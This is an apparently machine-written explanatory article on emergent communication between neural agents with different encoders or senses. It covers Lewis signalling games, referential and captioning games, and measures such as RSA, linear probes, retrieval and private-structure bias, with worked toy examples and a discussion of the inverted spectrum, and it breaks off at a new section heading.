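# Emergent communication between neural agents that perceive differently

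## The games, the agents and what understanding each other can mean

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning in which researchers let neural networks invent their own code instead of teaching them a human language. Two or more networks play a game that rewards them for exchanging useful messages. The messages consist of symbols that mean nothing at the start, and any meaning they acquire comes from playing the game. In their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) give two reasons for the work. It may help explain how human language evolved, and it may help artificial systems solve problems with each other and with people.

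Networks that perceive differently pose a practical difficulty. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, give the example of two industrial robots, or two self-driving cars, from different makers. One may process its camera images with a network trained on labelled photographs, the other with a network of a different design trained without labels. Suppose two such cars are on the same street, with five vehicles in view, and the first has to signal to the second which vehicle is about to pull out. They share no list of labels, and neither has access to the other's internal computations. Trial and error may still lead them to signals that work, but it is an open question whether those signals would describe the street as the first car perceives it, as the second does, or as neither does.

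An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as an image or a sound, into a vector, which is a list of numbers called features. Each vector is a point in the encoder's feature space, where inputs that the encoder treats as similar lie close together. One encoder may place a red van next to a red bus and far from a white van, while another does the reverse. An agent consists of an encoder and trainable parts that produce and read messages. The agent's private perception is its encoder's feature space, especially which inputs are neighbours there, and the other agent has no access to that space.

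In many of the experiments the encoder is frozen, meaning that training leaves its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) unchanged. Mahaut and colleagues freeze it because the owner of a robot may not want to retrain a vision system that already does its job, or may not have access to its weights. Their speaking agents learn only a thin layer of 6,000 to 264,000 weights on top of a vision network with more than 20 million. Freezing also makes it easier to study faithfulness. Training can shift the messages towards the agent's perception or towards its partner, but it can't change the perception, which can therefore serve as a fixed standard.

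A message is usually a short sequence of tokens, each drawn from a fixed list of, say, 100 symbols. Tokens are discrete, like words, so there is no symbol halfway between "a" and "b". A message that describes one particular input is called a caption. The agent that sends a message is the speaker and the agent that receives it is the listener, though many papers use "sender" and "receiver". To "speak" is to output tokens and to "read" a caption is to compute something from it, and neither verb implies that the agent has a mind.

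### Lewis's signalling game

The simplest model of how signals acquire meaning comes from philosophy. It answers the old puzzle of how people could have agreed on what words mean before they had a language to agree in. David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that they did not need one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his view, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it lasts because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Driving on the right is the standard example.

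Lewis's signalling game applies this to meaning. Chance picks a state of the world. The speaker observes the state and sends a signal. The listener observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players receive 1 if the listener chooses it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the road ahead is either clear or blocked, with equal probability, the signals are "a" and "b", and the acts are to go and to wait. The speaker has four possible plans, each assigning a signal to each state. The listener also has four, each assigning an act to each signal, which makes sixteen combinations. Two combinations succeed every time. In one, "a" means the road is clear and "b" means it is blocked; in the other, the meanings are swapped. Two more combinations fail every time, because the listener takes each signal to mean the opposite of what the speaker means. The remaining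 twelve succeed half the time, because the speaker ignores the road, the listener ignores the signal, or both.

Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. Both earn the same payoff, so Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, calls the meaning of the signals "purely conventional". With three states and three signals, there are six equally good signalling systems.

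The players may also fail to find a signalling system. If the speaker always sends "a" and the listener always goes, neither can improve the result by changing only its own plan. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. Skyrms reports that in a standard model of evolution, almost every population reaches a signalling system when there are two equally likely states. When one state is more likely, or when there are three states, some populations get stuck with signals that carry little or no information.

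People behave in much the same way. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues put students in groups of twelve, with six speakers and six listeners. They formed new pairs each round and paid the students according to their success. The instructions did not mention communication. The groups quickly developed a code in the simplest game, but were less likely to do so when there were three states or when one of two states was more common.

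Neural agents assign meanings to tokens arbitrarily. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), ten pairs of agents learned the same task from ten random starting points, and no two pairs arrived at the same assignment of tokens to states. Messages between agents that had trained together raised mean accuracy by 0.288. When the experimenters paired a speaker from one run with a listener from another, in all 90 possible ways, the average gain was only 0.001. In 51 of the 90 pairings, the messages lowered accuracy because the listener mapped tokens to the wrong states.

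### The referential game

Lewis's players receive a ready-made list of states, whereas an agent that looks through a camera must first divide the scene into states, which depends on how it perceives. The deep-learning line of research starts with *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), which replaced the states with photographs of 463 kinds of object, from cats to cars. The speaker and the listener each got two pictures. The speaker was also told which one was the target, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener, who had the pictures in random order, had to pick the target, and both agents received 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. After training, they succeeded in 99 to 100% of test games.

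One of the two speaker designs reached 99% while using only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object. Two symbols can be enough if the speaker compares both pictures before sending a message, because the message then only has to indicate which one is the target. Later experiments removed this shortcut. In Havrylov and Titov's *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), the speaker sees only the target, the listener must find it among 127 other images, and the message is a sequence of up to 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000.

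This is the general form of the referential game, and Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, write it down as follows. Draw a target *t* and some distractors, and call the whole set of candidates *C*. The speaker's encoder turns the target into a vector *u*. From *u*, the speaker's decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, samples one, computes the probabilities for the next position, and so on until it has a message *m*. The listener's message reader turns *m* into a vector *z*, and the listener's own encoder turns each candidate *c* into a vector *v(c)*. The listener scores each candidate by the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they point the same way, and converts the scores into probabilities:

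p(c | m) = exp(z · v(c)) / Σ exp(z · v(c′)), where the sum runs over all candidates c′ in C.

The listener then picks a candidate *t′*, and the reward *R* is 1 if *t′* is the target and 0 if not. Training raises the value of

R × [log p(m | u) + log p(t′ | m)].

After a win, the update makes the speaker more likely to send the same message for that target and the listener more likely to make the same choice when it receives that message. Training uses no human labels for the pictures, and the two agents share no weights.

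Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved a result that shows what this kind of training asks of the agents. They worked mainly with a close relative of the game, in which the listener must reconstruct the object instead of picking it out, and then extended the result to picking games. The quantity that training reduces splits exactly into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + E[KL(ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m))].

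The first part, H(X | M), which Rita and colleagues call the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object *X* that remains once the message *M* is known. It is zero when each message fits only one object. If four pictures are equally likely and the speaker uses one token for two of them and a second token for the other two, one bit of uncertainty remains, however good the listener is. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, compares the actual listener's guesses, ρ, with those of an ideal listener, ρ*, who knows the speaker's habits perfectly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and E is the average over messages. The pairs of strangers described above had a problem of the second kind, because a speaker's code can be perfectly unambiguous even when the listener has learned a different one.

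Neither part refers to how the agents perceive. *X* is the identity of the object, so the reward doesn't require a faithful description. Any code works if it identifies the object and the receiving agent can interpret it, whether or not similar-looking objects get similar messages. Perception can still affect the code indirectly, because some codes are easier to learn than others with a given encoder.

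Discrete tokens make the speaker hard to train. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which computes a gradient showing how a tiny change in each weight would change the final error. A tiny change in the speaker's weights shifts the token probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or jumps to another, so no gradient can pass from the listener back to the speaker. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, does not need this gradient. It samples messages and uses the reward to make successful ones more probable. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the sampled token during training with a smooth blend of all tokens, weighted heavily towards one, so that gradients can pass through.

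The choice between them affects what agents learn and how fast. A listener trained on blends can perform worse when it receives discrete tokens, and Havrylov and Titov found that this reduced communication success by up to 20%. To avoid this, they sent the discrete token forward and used the blend only to compute gradients. Agents then converged in about a fifth of the updates that REINFORCE usually needed, although REINFORCE did better when messages had just one token. REINFORCE is also sensitive to the size of the bonus that researchers add for varied messages to keep the speaker exploring. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) reports that a small bonus was crucial for success, while a large one prevented communication. Mahaut and colleagues avoided these problems in their main experiments by letting agents send vectors of 16 or 64 continuous numbers, which makes training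 easy but makes the messages less like words.

### A game without a shared reward

A shared reward makes it harder to tell whether captions stay true to each agent's perception, since a caption may survive merely because it helps the partner score. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) studies a captioning game without a shared reward. Two agents receive the same photograph. One proposes a caption, and the other adopts it or keeps its own, depending on which better fits the listener's visual features. The listener then trains on the caption it has chosen, and the agents swap roles. No gradient passes between the agents, and neither has to pick out a target. Any agreement has to come through captions that each agent has accepted on the basis of its own perception. The referential game, by contrast, rewards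 a caption for its effect on the listener's choice, so the speaker's perception matters only as far as it helps produce that effect.

### Three ways to perceive differently

The mildest difference is when the agents see different pictures of the same thing. In a second version of their game, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni gave the speaker a photograph of a Chihuahua and the listener one of a Boston Terrier when the target was "dog". Both agents' features came from the same vision network, so the same pictures were alike for both, but the agents didn't share the details of a single image. This was meant to stop them from relying on the background or lighting and push them towards what dogs have in common. Ochiai and colleagues use a gentler variant in all their experiments, in which each agent gets its own random crop of the same photograph, sometimes mirrored.

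Agents differ more deeply when they have different encoders. Both may receive the same photograph and still place different images near it in their feature spaces. Mahaut and colleagues combine seven vision networks that differ in architecture, training images and whether training used labels. Ochiai and colleagues pair a large DINOv2 network first with a smaller DINOv2 network and then with MAE, a network trained in a different way. The two feature spaces are moderately similar in the first pairing and hardly similar at all in the second.

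Agents can also perceive through different senses. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) give the speaker a sound, such as a dog's bark, and the listener must find the matching image. No feature of one raw input, such as the bark's pitch or the dog's fur colour, has a counterpart in the other, so the agents can connect the sound and the image only through the thing they both represent.

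### Five things that "understanding" can mean

The experiments in this field measure understanding between agents in at least five different ways, and a pair of agents can do well on one measure and badly on another. Winning the game therefore doesn't by itself show that two agents understand each other.

*Task success* is how often the listener picks the right target. *Agreement* is how far two agents give the same captions to the same inputs, or how far they match in which inputs get similar captions. *Fit to own perception* is how far an agent's captions reflect the structure of its own feature space. *Transfer* is how much information one agent's captions carry about the input as the other agent perceives it. *Conceptual content* is how far the captions follow categories that people use, such as dog or chair. Researchers have a formula for each, but a toy example is enough to show that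 they are separate.

Two agents, A and B, play a game with four pictures: a red car, a blue car, a red bus and a blue bus. Both agents register colour and type of vehicle, but with different weight. Changing the colour moves a picture by three units in A's feature space, and changing the vehicle moves it by one. In B's space these distances are swapped. Each caption is a single token, "a" or "b", and each listener has learned to interpret its partner's captions as well as possible. The listener chooses between the target and one other picture, drawn at random. A rough gauge of fit and transfer is the share of the variation in an agent's features that the captions account for. Captions that give the colour account for 3²/(3² + 1²) = 9/10 of the variation in A's space and 1/10 in B's.

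| Code | Task success | Same token for the same picture | A's captions: fit to A / transfer to B | B's captions: fit to B / transfer to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "a" | 50% | always | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Both name the colour, with the same tokens | 83% | always | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% |
| A names the colour, B names the vehicle | 83% | half the time | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| Both name the vehicle, with the tokens swapped | 83% | never | 10% / 90% | 90% / 10% |

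High agreement between agents means little unless we also know how much their messages distinguish. Agents that always say "a" agree completely but convey nothing. Ochiai and colleagues saw something close to this when they made their agents accept every proposed caption. The two agents' captions became similar in pattern, but on average only about 3.5 distinct captions remained, compared with about 91 under the normal rule.

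The other three codes all win 83% of games. The listener is certain to be right when the two pictures differ in the property named, which holds for two of the three possible distractors, and has to guess in the remaining case. The codes differ in almost everything except this score, so a researcher could not use it to tell them apart. When both agents name the colour, they have a common language, but it mainly reflects A's perception, and B's captions ignore most of what separates the pictures for B. When each agent names what matters most in its own space, both are faithful to their own perception but they no longer have a common language. One token per caption is too few for these agents to achieve both.

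A second token would remove the conflict, since each caption could then give both the colour and the vehicle. Real feature spaces are harder to fit into a caption. The DINOv2 network that Ochiai and colleagues use produces 768 numbers per image, while their captions have five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The captions have to leave out much of the detail, and when the agents have different encoders, it matters which agent's detail is left out.

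Unlike the captions in the toy example, agents' captions may pick out things people have no words for. Suppose that two agents receive identical photographs and that a caption records whether each of five fixed pixels is bright or dark. If the pixels vary independently and each is bright half the time, the 32 possible captions let a listener with one distractor to rule out be right about 98% of the time. Yet no caption names a dog, a chair or any other category, and the code fails if the listener gets a different photograph of the same dog. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) identifies relying on such low-level image content as an easy way for agents to win. The worry is realistic, since Bouchacourt and Baroni found in *How agents see things* (2018) that agents trained on photographs could then play successfully with random noise.

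In the code with swapped tokens, A and B never use the same token for the same picture, but they sort the pictures into the same two groups. A measure that compares only the groupings would therefore show perfect agreement. Whether that measure is suitable depends on the purpose. It is clearly unsuitable for predicting whether a third agent could learn one code and use it to talk to both.

Pairs of trained agents often use different codes yet understand each other. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) tests for this by having an agent play with a copy of itself. Two agents that had trained together succeeded at a high rate with each other but not with their own copies, so each had learned to read its partner's code but not its own. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), even agents in perfectly symmetric roles developed separate codes, or idiolects. *Emergent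 Linguistic Phenomena* concluded that three agents are enough for a common language to develop.

Later evidence suggests that having many agents is not enough to produce a shared code. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compares two kinds of population, both of which reach 95% success. When half of the agents only speak and the other half only listen, the speakers keep using different sets of symbols and the listeners adapt to each of them. When every agent does both, the population settles on a single shared code. An agent that must use the same internal representations for speaking and listening has a reason to use symbols the same way it interprets them.

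## How fit, agreement and transfer are measured

Suppose two agents have finished training and each has captioned the same 5,000 photographs. A researcher now has two captions and two feature vectors for every photograph. The vectors can't be compared directly because they may differ in length, and even if they don't, the tenth number in one agent's vector has nothing to do with the tenth in the other's.

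Vectors from two different feature spaces can't be compared directly, so researchers usually compare distances instead. For example, they can check in each space whether the red van lies closer to the red bus or to the white van, and then compare the two answers.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare patterns of brain activity with computer models. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The researcher picks a set of items and measures the distance between every two of them in each of two spaces. The two lists of distances correlate if pairs that are far apart in one space tend to be far apart in the other.

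Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the ranks of the distances, because there is seldom reason to expect that a distance twice as large in one space will also be twice as large in the other. Spearman's correlation ranks the distances in each space from smallest to largest, gives tied distances the average of the ranks they occupy, and computes the ordinary correlation of these ranks. The result lies between −1 and 1.

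Ochiai and colleagues compare captions using the Hamming distance, which is the share of positions at which two captions have different tokens. The five-token captions "k k d a p" and "k m d a r" differ in the second and fifth positions, so their distance is 2/5. For images, they use the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two images' feature vectors.

Four images are enough to work an example by hand: a red ball, a red cube, a blue ball and a blue cube. In agent A's feature space, the squared distance between two images is 0.8 if they differ in colour, 0.2 if they differ in shape and 1.0 if they differ in both. For agent B, a colour difference counts 0.2 and a shape difference 0.8. Both agents give one-token captions that name only the colour, and they use the same tokens. The four images form six pairs, two of each kind. (Squaring the distances does not affect their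 ranks.)

| The two images differ in | A's squared distance (rank) | B's squared distance (rank) | Caption distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only (2 pairs) | 0.2 (1.5) | 0.8 (3.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| Colour only (2 pairs) | 0.8 (3.5) | 0.2 (1.5) | 1 (4.5) |
| Both (2 pairs) | 1.0 (5.5) | 1.0 (5.5) | 1 (4.5) |

The average rank is 3.5. Subtracting it leaves −2, 0 and 2 for A's perception and −2, 1 and 1 for the captions, with each value occurring twice. The correlation is the sum of the products, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

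2 × [(−2)(−2) + (0)(1) + (2)(1)] / √(16 × 12) = 12 / 13.86 = 0.87.

The same calculation gives exactly 0 between the captions and B's perception, and 0.5 between the two perceptions.

An RSA score measures different things depending on which two spaces it compares. RSA between the two agents' captions measures agreement, which is 1 here and would still be 1 if B swapped its two tokens. RSA between an agent's captions and its own features measures fit to its own perception, which is 0.87 for A and 0 for B. RSA between an agent's captions and its partner's features measures transfer, which is 0 from A to B and 0.87 from B to A. RSA between the two agents' features shows how differently they perceive.

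B can still learn the colour from the captions, even though its score is 0. The score is 0 because two effects cancel: the captions place images that differ in both colour and shape far apart, which matches B's standard, but they also separate colours more than shapes, which conflicts with it.

### Private-structure bias

The two perceptions correlate at 0.5 because images that differ in both respects are far apart for both agents. Real encoders overlap too, which makes plain RSA hard to interpret. Captions that follow A's perception will usually correlate with B's as well, merely because A's perception does. Partial correlation removes this overlap. It estimates how strongly the captions *t* go with A's perception after subtracting from both whatever B's perception could have predicted:

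ρ(t, A | B) = [ρ(t, A) − ρ(t, B) × ρ(A, B)] / √{[1 − ρ(t, B)²] × [1 − ρ(A, B)²]}.

In the example, this is (0.87 − 0 × 0.5) / √(1 × 0.75) = 1. If A and B are swapped, it is (0 − 0.87 × 0.5) / √(0.25 × 0.75) = −1. The part of B's perception that A's cannot account for is the extra weight B gives to shape over colour, whereas the captions give extra weight to colour over shape.

These values are so extreme because the example is so small. It has only three kinds of pair, so after subtracting the average and one agent's perception, the distances can vary in only one way, and what is left must either match or oppose perfectly. The values are far smaller with thousands of photographs. In Ochiai and colleagues' experiments, they stay below 0.15 for agents that communicate.

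Ochiai and colleagues subtract one partial correlation from the other and call the result the private-structure bias. For an agent X with partner Y it is

Δ(X) = ρ(t of X, X | Y) − ρ(t of X, Y | X).

A positive value means that X's captions follow X's perception more closely than Y's perception. In the example, the bias is 1 − (−1) = 2 for A and −2 for B, the largest values possible. Two agents that use identical captions always have exactly opposite biases, because the formula subtracts the same two numbers in the opposite order. A common language that leans towards one agent therefore gives that agent a positive bias and the other a negative one. If each agent described the images in its own terms, both biases would be positive.

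A bias near zero can mean that the captions reflect structure common to both perceptions, which is how Ochiai and colleagues interpret it, or that they reflect neither perception. The bias therefore has to be interpreted alongside the plain RSA scores. It is undefined when the two agents have the same encoder, because the formula then divides by zero.

### Probes and retrieval

RSA compares patterns of distances, and the patterns may match well even when the captions carry little detail. A linear probe measures the amount of detail more directly. It is a simple statistical model, fitted after training, that predicts an agent's visual features from captions by adding up a contribution from each token. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in the features that it predicts.

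Ochiai and colleagues fit the probe on about 118,000 training images and test it on 5,000 others. They first convert the features into principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, then keep the top 64 and weight each in proportion to the variation it accounts for. As a control, they shuffle the captions among the training images, refit the probe and subtract the new score, averaged over five shuffles, from the original. Shuffled captions contain the same tokens in the same proportions but have no connection with the images, so any score the probe still gets from them is unrelated to content.

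In the four-image example, a colour caption determines the colour component exactly but gives no information about the shape component. It therefore explains 80% of the variance in A's features and 20% of the variance in B's. As with RSA, the score measures fit when the features come from the agent that produced the captions, and transfer when they come from its partner.

A probe shows that A's captions contain information about B's features, but the probe is the researcher's model, and B may be unable to extract the same information. Cross-agent retrieval tests whether B can match A's captions to images. B's text encoder turns one of A's captions into a vector, and B's visual encoder does the same for ten images, including the one A captioned. The score is how often that image is the best match for the caption. In the reverse version, B starts with an image and chooses among ten of A's captions.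 Guessing would succeed 10% of the time in either direction.

If A used a perfectly informative code that B had never learned, the probe would score well and retrieval would fail. Both measures depend on what Rita and colleagues call the information loss, but only retrieval depends on the co-adaptation loss. In a referential game, retrieval is nearly the same as task success because the agents train on this kind of choice. In the captioning game, a good retrieval score is a by-product of the captions the agents have accepted.

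Suppose the listener in the example has to find the target among all four images. The colour caption narrows the choice to two, so the listener is right half the time, whichever agent is listening. Giving the agents a second token, so that every caption names both colour and shape, changes only some of the scores.

| Measure | Colour only: A / B | Colour and shape: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Right image out of four | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
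| RSA between the two agents' captions | 1 | 1 |
| RSA of captions with own perception | 0.87 / 0 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Variance explained in own features | 80% / 20% | 100% / 100% |
| Partial correlation with own perception | +1 / −1 | +1 / +1 |
| Private-structure bias | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 |

For A, adding the second token doubles the success rate and raises the variance explained from 80% to 100%, but the RSA score stays at 0.87. With colour captions, a difference in colour alone wrongly counts as much as a difference in both colour and shape. With the fuller captions, it wrongly counts as much as a difference in shape alone, because the Hamming distance gives every position the same weight. Measured against A's ranks, the two errors lower the score by exactly the same amount, so RSA is a poor guide to how much a caption conveys.

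R² has the opposite weakness. If each of four images had its own unrelated token, the tokens would explain all the variance for both agents, even though the captions of similar images would be no more alike than those of dissimilar images.

Neither measure works well when a token's meaning depends on other tokens. Suppose a two-token caption means "red" when its tokens are the same and "blue" when they differ. A listener could learn this code perfectly, but "aa" and "bb", which both mean red, have the largest possible Hamming distance. A linear probe, which adds up the contributions of single tokens, would detect no link between tokens and color if all four captions were equally common.

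None of these scores refers to human categories, so conceptual content has to be measured separately. Ochiai and colleagues use photographs in which people have labelled the objects. For each caption that both agents gave to at least ten of the same photographs, they compute how many kinds of object those photographs effectively contain. A caption whose photographs showed dogs and chairs equally often, and nothing else, would score 2. Bouchacourt and Baroni used another test, in which the agents play the game on random noise.

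### Ties, collapse and messages that nobody uses

The Hamming distance between two five-token captions can only be a whole number from zero to five, so many of the roughly 12.5 million pairs formed by the 5,000 test images must have tied distances. Nili and colleagues warn that Spearman's correlation overrates models that predict many equal distances, such as a model that only sorts items into categories, and they recommend Kendall's tau-a instead. Tau-a checks whether each pair of distances is in the same order in both lists, and gives no credit for ties. On this measure, the fit of the colour captions to A's perception drops from 0.87 to 0.53, because 8 of the 15 comparisons among the six distances agree and the other 7 are tied in the captions.

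Ochiai and colleagues recalculated the biases with tau-b, a variant that allows for ties but penalises them less. The biases shrank to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times their former size but kept their signs, which is fairly reassuring about their direction. Each bias also compares a single set of captions with two sets of features, so the same ties enter both halves of the formula. Comparing RSA scores between experiments is riskier if the agents in one of them use far fewer captions.

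Using fewer captions creates more ties between caption distances. If one caption serves for every image, all the distances are zero and RSA cannot be computed. This happened in one run in which Ochiai and colleagues made the agents accept every proposal, and they left that starting point out of all their results. A collapse to a handful of captions is easier to overlook because RSA can stay high. In the remaining runs with this rule, the RSA between the agents' captions averaged 0.77, not far below the 0.87 of the normal rule, but the probe score across agents was 0.04 instead of 0.29. Counting the different captions is a simple way to detect such a collapse.

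Repeated captions can also distort retrieval scores. When an agent must choose among ten captions and several are identical, the result depends on how the program breaks ties. In runs where the agents accepted proposals at random, caption-to-image retrieval was exactly at chance, 10.0%, while image-to-caption retrieval reached 47.8%. Captions that carry no information about their images should not produce such a high score in the second direction. The program probably broke ties in favor of the correct caption, so the caption-to-image score is safer to rely on.

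RSA and probe scores are also limited because neither involves a listener. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which the messages an agent receives change its behaviour. They found a case in which positive signalling developed without positive listening.

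Lowe and colleagues trained agents on games in which two players acted at the same time and the payoffs depended on both choices. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and each agent sent one symbol before acting. After training, the symbols carried information about the sender's next action. When each agent had two actions to choose from, the mutual information between symbol and action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 0.202. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents but replaced every symbol with a random one before it arrived. The mutual information between the symbol an agent sent and its action was still 0.198, even though the symbol could not have influenced the other agent.

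They also measured what they call the causal influence of communication by holding a game fixed, substituting each possible message in turn, and recording how far the listener's choice of action shifted. The message made almost no difference in 89% of games with two actions and in 99.9% of games with eight. The messages added little to what the agents could already work out from the payoffs.

The signalling was a side effect of the agents' design. Each agent computed its action and its message from the same internal layers. Those layers learned to separate situations that call for different actions, so the messages also differed between those situations, even when the experimenters left the message output untrained. With separate networks for acting and signalling, the mutual information fell to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this is common, and their game made messages easy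 to ignore because each agent could often do without the other's message.

Captioning agents could mislead a researcher in a similar way. An agent's decoder generates captions from its encoder's output, so the captions may partly fit the agent's own perception even if the partner doesn't use them. Lowe and colleagues accept task success as an adequate measure in referential games, where the agents only send and receive messages. It is also adequate for retrieval, because the partner's text encoder has to process the caption. Lowe and colleagues advise against simply blanking out the messages after training to see whether performance drops. A network may fail on blank messages because it wasn't trained on any, even if the real ones contained nothing useful.

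### Locke's inverted spectrum

Even a perfect score on all these measures would not show that two agents using the same word have the same experience. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both people would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and both would tell the flowers apart equally well, so the difference "could never be known". Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces the many versions of this "inverted spectrum" back to Locke.

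Networks have an exact counterpart that does not require them to feel anything. Suppose agent C has the same encoder as agent A from the example, except that the vectors for the red and blue balls are swapped, as are those for the red and blue cubes. Every squared distance stays the same, so the two balls are still 0.8 apart and the two red objects 0.2. RSA between A and C is therefore exactly 1, although the two encoders give every image a different vector. RSA uses only distances, so a change that preserves all of them does not affect it. Rotating or mirroring a feature space always preserves distances, but swapping red for blue does so here only because this particular space is symmetric.

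RSA also assumes that the red ball in one space corresponds to the red ball in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, dropped this assumption. Their method takes two sets of distances without labels and searches for the matching of items that best preserves them. They applied it to similarity judgments about 93 colours. The judgments of people with typical colour vision correlated at 0.77 with those of the language model GPT-4 and at 0.71 with distances in LAB, a standard colour model. Despite these similar correlations, the method matched 91.4% of the colours correctly for GPT-4 and only 4.3% for LAB (chance is 1.1%). A fairly high RSA score may thus reflect broad groupings even when individual items match poorly.

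Matching without labels could reveal an inversion in a lopsided space, because the best match for one agent's red would then be the other's green. It can't in a symmetric space, where A and C can be matched equally well in four ways: with nothing swapped, the colours swapped, the shapes swapped, or both swapped.

Human colour experience appears to be asymmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that yellows are most vivid when light, and that people can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green. A person whose hues were the opposite of everyone else's would call the most vivid blues lighter than the most vivid yellows, which would reveal the inversion. Defenders of the thought experiment answer that it only needs some possible perceiver with a symmetric space of perceived qualities. Sydney Shoemaker suggested vision in black, white and grey,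 and Ned Block suggested creatures whose colour experience lacks the human irregularities. Hilbert and Kalderon reply that every possible space of perceived qualities must be asymmetric.

### Can public use fix private content?

Applied to agents that exchange captions, the inverted spectrum yields an argument about what communication can establish:

1. An agent has access only to its partner's use of captions, that is, to which captions the partner gives to which inputs and how it responds to the captions it receives.
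2. For any agent, there could be another that uses captions in exactly the same way in every situation but perceives differently.
3. If use fixed private content, any two agents that used captions in the same way would have the same private content.
4. So use does not fix private content, and no amount of successful communication shows that two agents perceive alike.

The first premise describes the set-up of the captioning game, and the third only spells out what "fix" means. Philosophers dispute the second when it is applied to people, but for networks it follows from simple algebra. Suppose that A's encoder produces a vector *v* and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix *W*. If a new encoder produces *Qv* instead, where *Q* is a matrix that mirrors the feature space, and we replace *W* with *WQ*⁻¹, the next layer still computes *WQ*⁻¹*Qv* = *Wv*. Every caption and response stays the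 same, although the feature vectors have changed.

The structural reply is that the mirrored agent does not perceive differently in any way that matters. It draws on Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman's 1970 idea that a system can represent a square without anything inside it being square. The relations should correspond, so that things that are similar in the world have similar representations. They called this a second-order isomorphism. *Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation* explains it as a correspondence between two sets of similarities, rather than between shapes and their representations. If the content of a perceptual state is determined by its similarities to other states, then A and C have the same content, and RSA misses nothing when it ignores the inversion.

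The structural reply deals with inversion but not with the whole argument, because the way an agent uses words does not determine the similarities between its percepts either. The matrix *Q* can be any invertible matrix, not just a reflection. In the worked example, it halves all distances along the colour direction and doubles them along the shape direction, which turns A's feature space into B's. An agent with B's perception can therefore caption every image exactly as A does, and in the example it does, although RSA between the two perceptions is only 0.5. Someone who accepts the structural reply still needs to measure each agent's structure separately, because it cannot be inferred from the captions.

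Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, take the structural side but accept this point. By "qualia structure" they mean the relations among experiences, such as red being closer to pink than to blue. They state that having the same structure in language does not guarantee the same structure in experience, but they expect a shared language to bring people's qualia structures closer together. In their model, language emerges from the internal representations of many agents and then shapes those representations. An experiment with frozen encoders can test only how representations shape language, because captions cannot alter the features they describe.

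Taniguchi and colleagues connect networks to experience by assuming that relations among internal representations track relations among experiences. They call this a working assumption and say the true connection is complex and probably indirect. They also regard a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for a network to have experiences like a person's.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to treating matching structure as sufficient evidence of shared experience, even between people. He is responding to *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), which matched the colour structures of groups of people with typical colour vision without using labels. A University of Tokyo press release leaves the comparison of individuals to later studies. Allen points out that language models can also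 produce colour similarities that match people's, which does not show that the models consciously experience colour.

Experiments on emergent communication do not need to settle that dispute, because the private perception they study consists of distances that a researcher can compute. Agents A and C would receive the same fit score for the same captions, as they should under this definition, but A and B would not.

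## Success and agreement without shared concepts

Two agents can win nearly every game and process pictures in almost identical ways, even if their code doesn't reflect what the pictures show. Bouchacourt and Baroni found this in 2018 when they repeated the first referential game with photographs and compared the agents' internal representations using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

The original experiment had given some reason to hope that symbols would follow human categories. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the 463 kinds of object by the symbol that the speaker used most often for each. They then measured purity, the share of objects that belonged to the most common broad category in their group, such as mammal or weapon. Purity was 41%, compared with 18% for symbols assigned at random. It rose to 45% when the agents saw different pictures of the same objects, which Lazaridou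 and colleagues took as a sign that the change had worked. But the chance level also rose, to 24%, so the margin over chance shrank slightly.

### Agents that drifted from their input together

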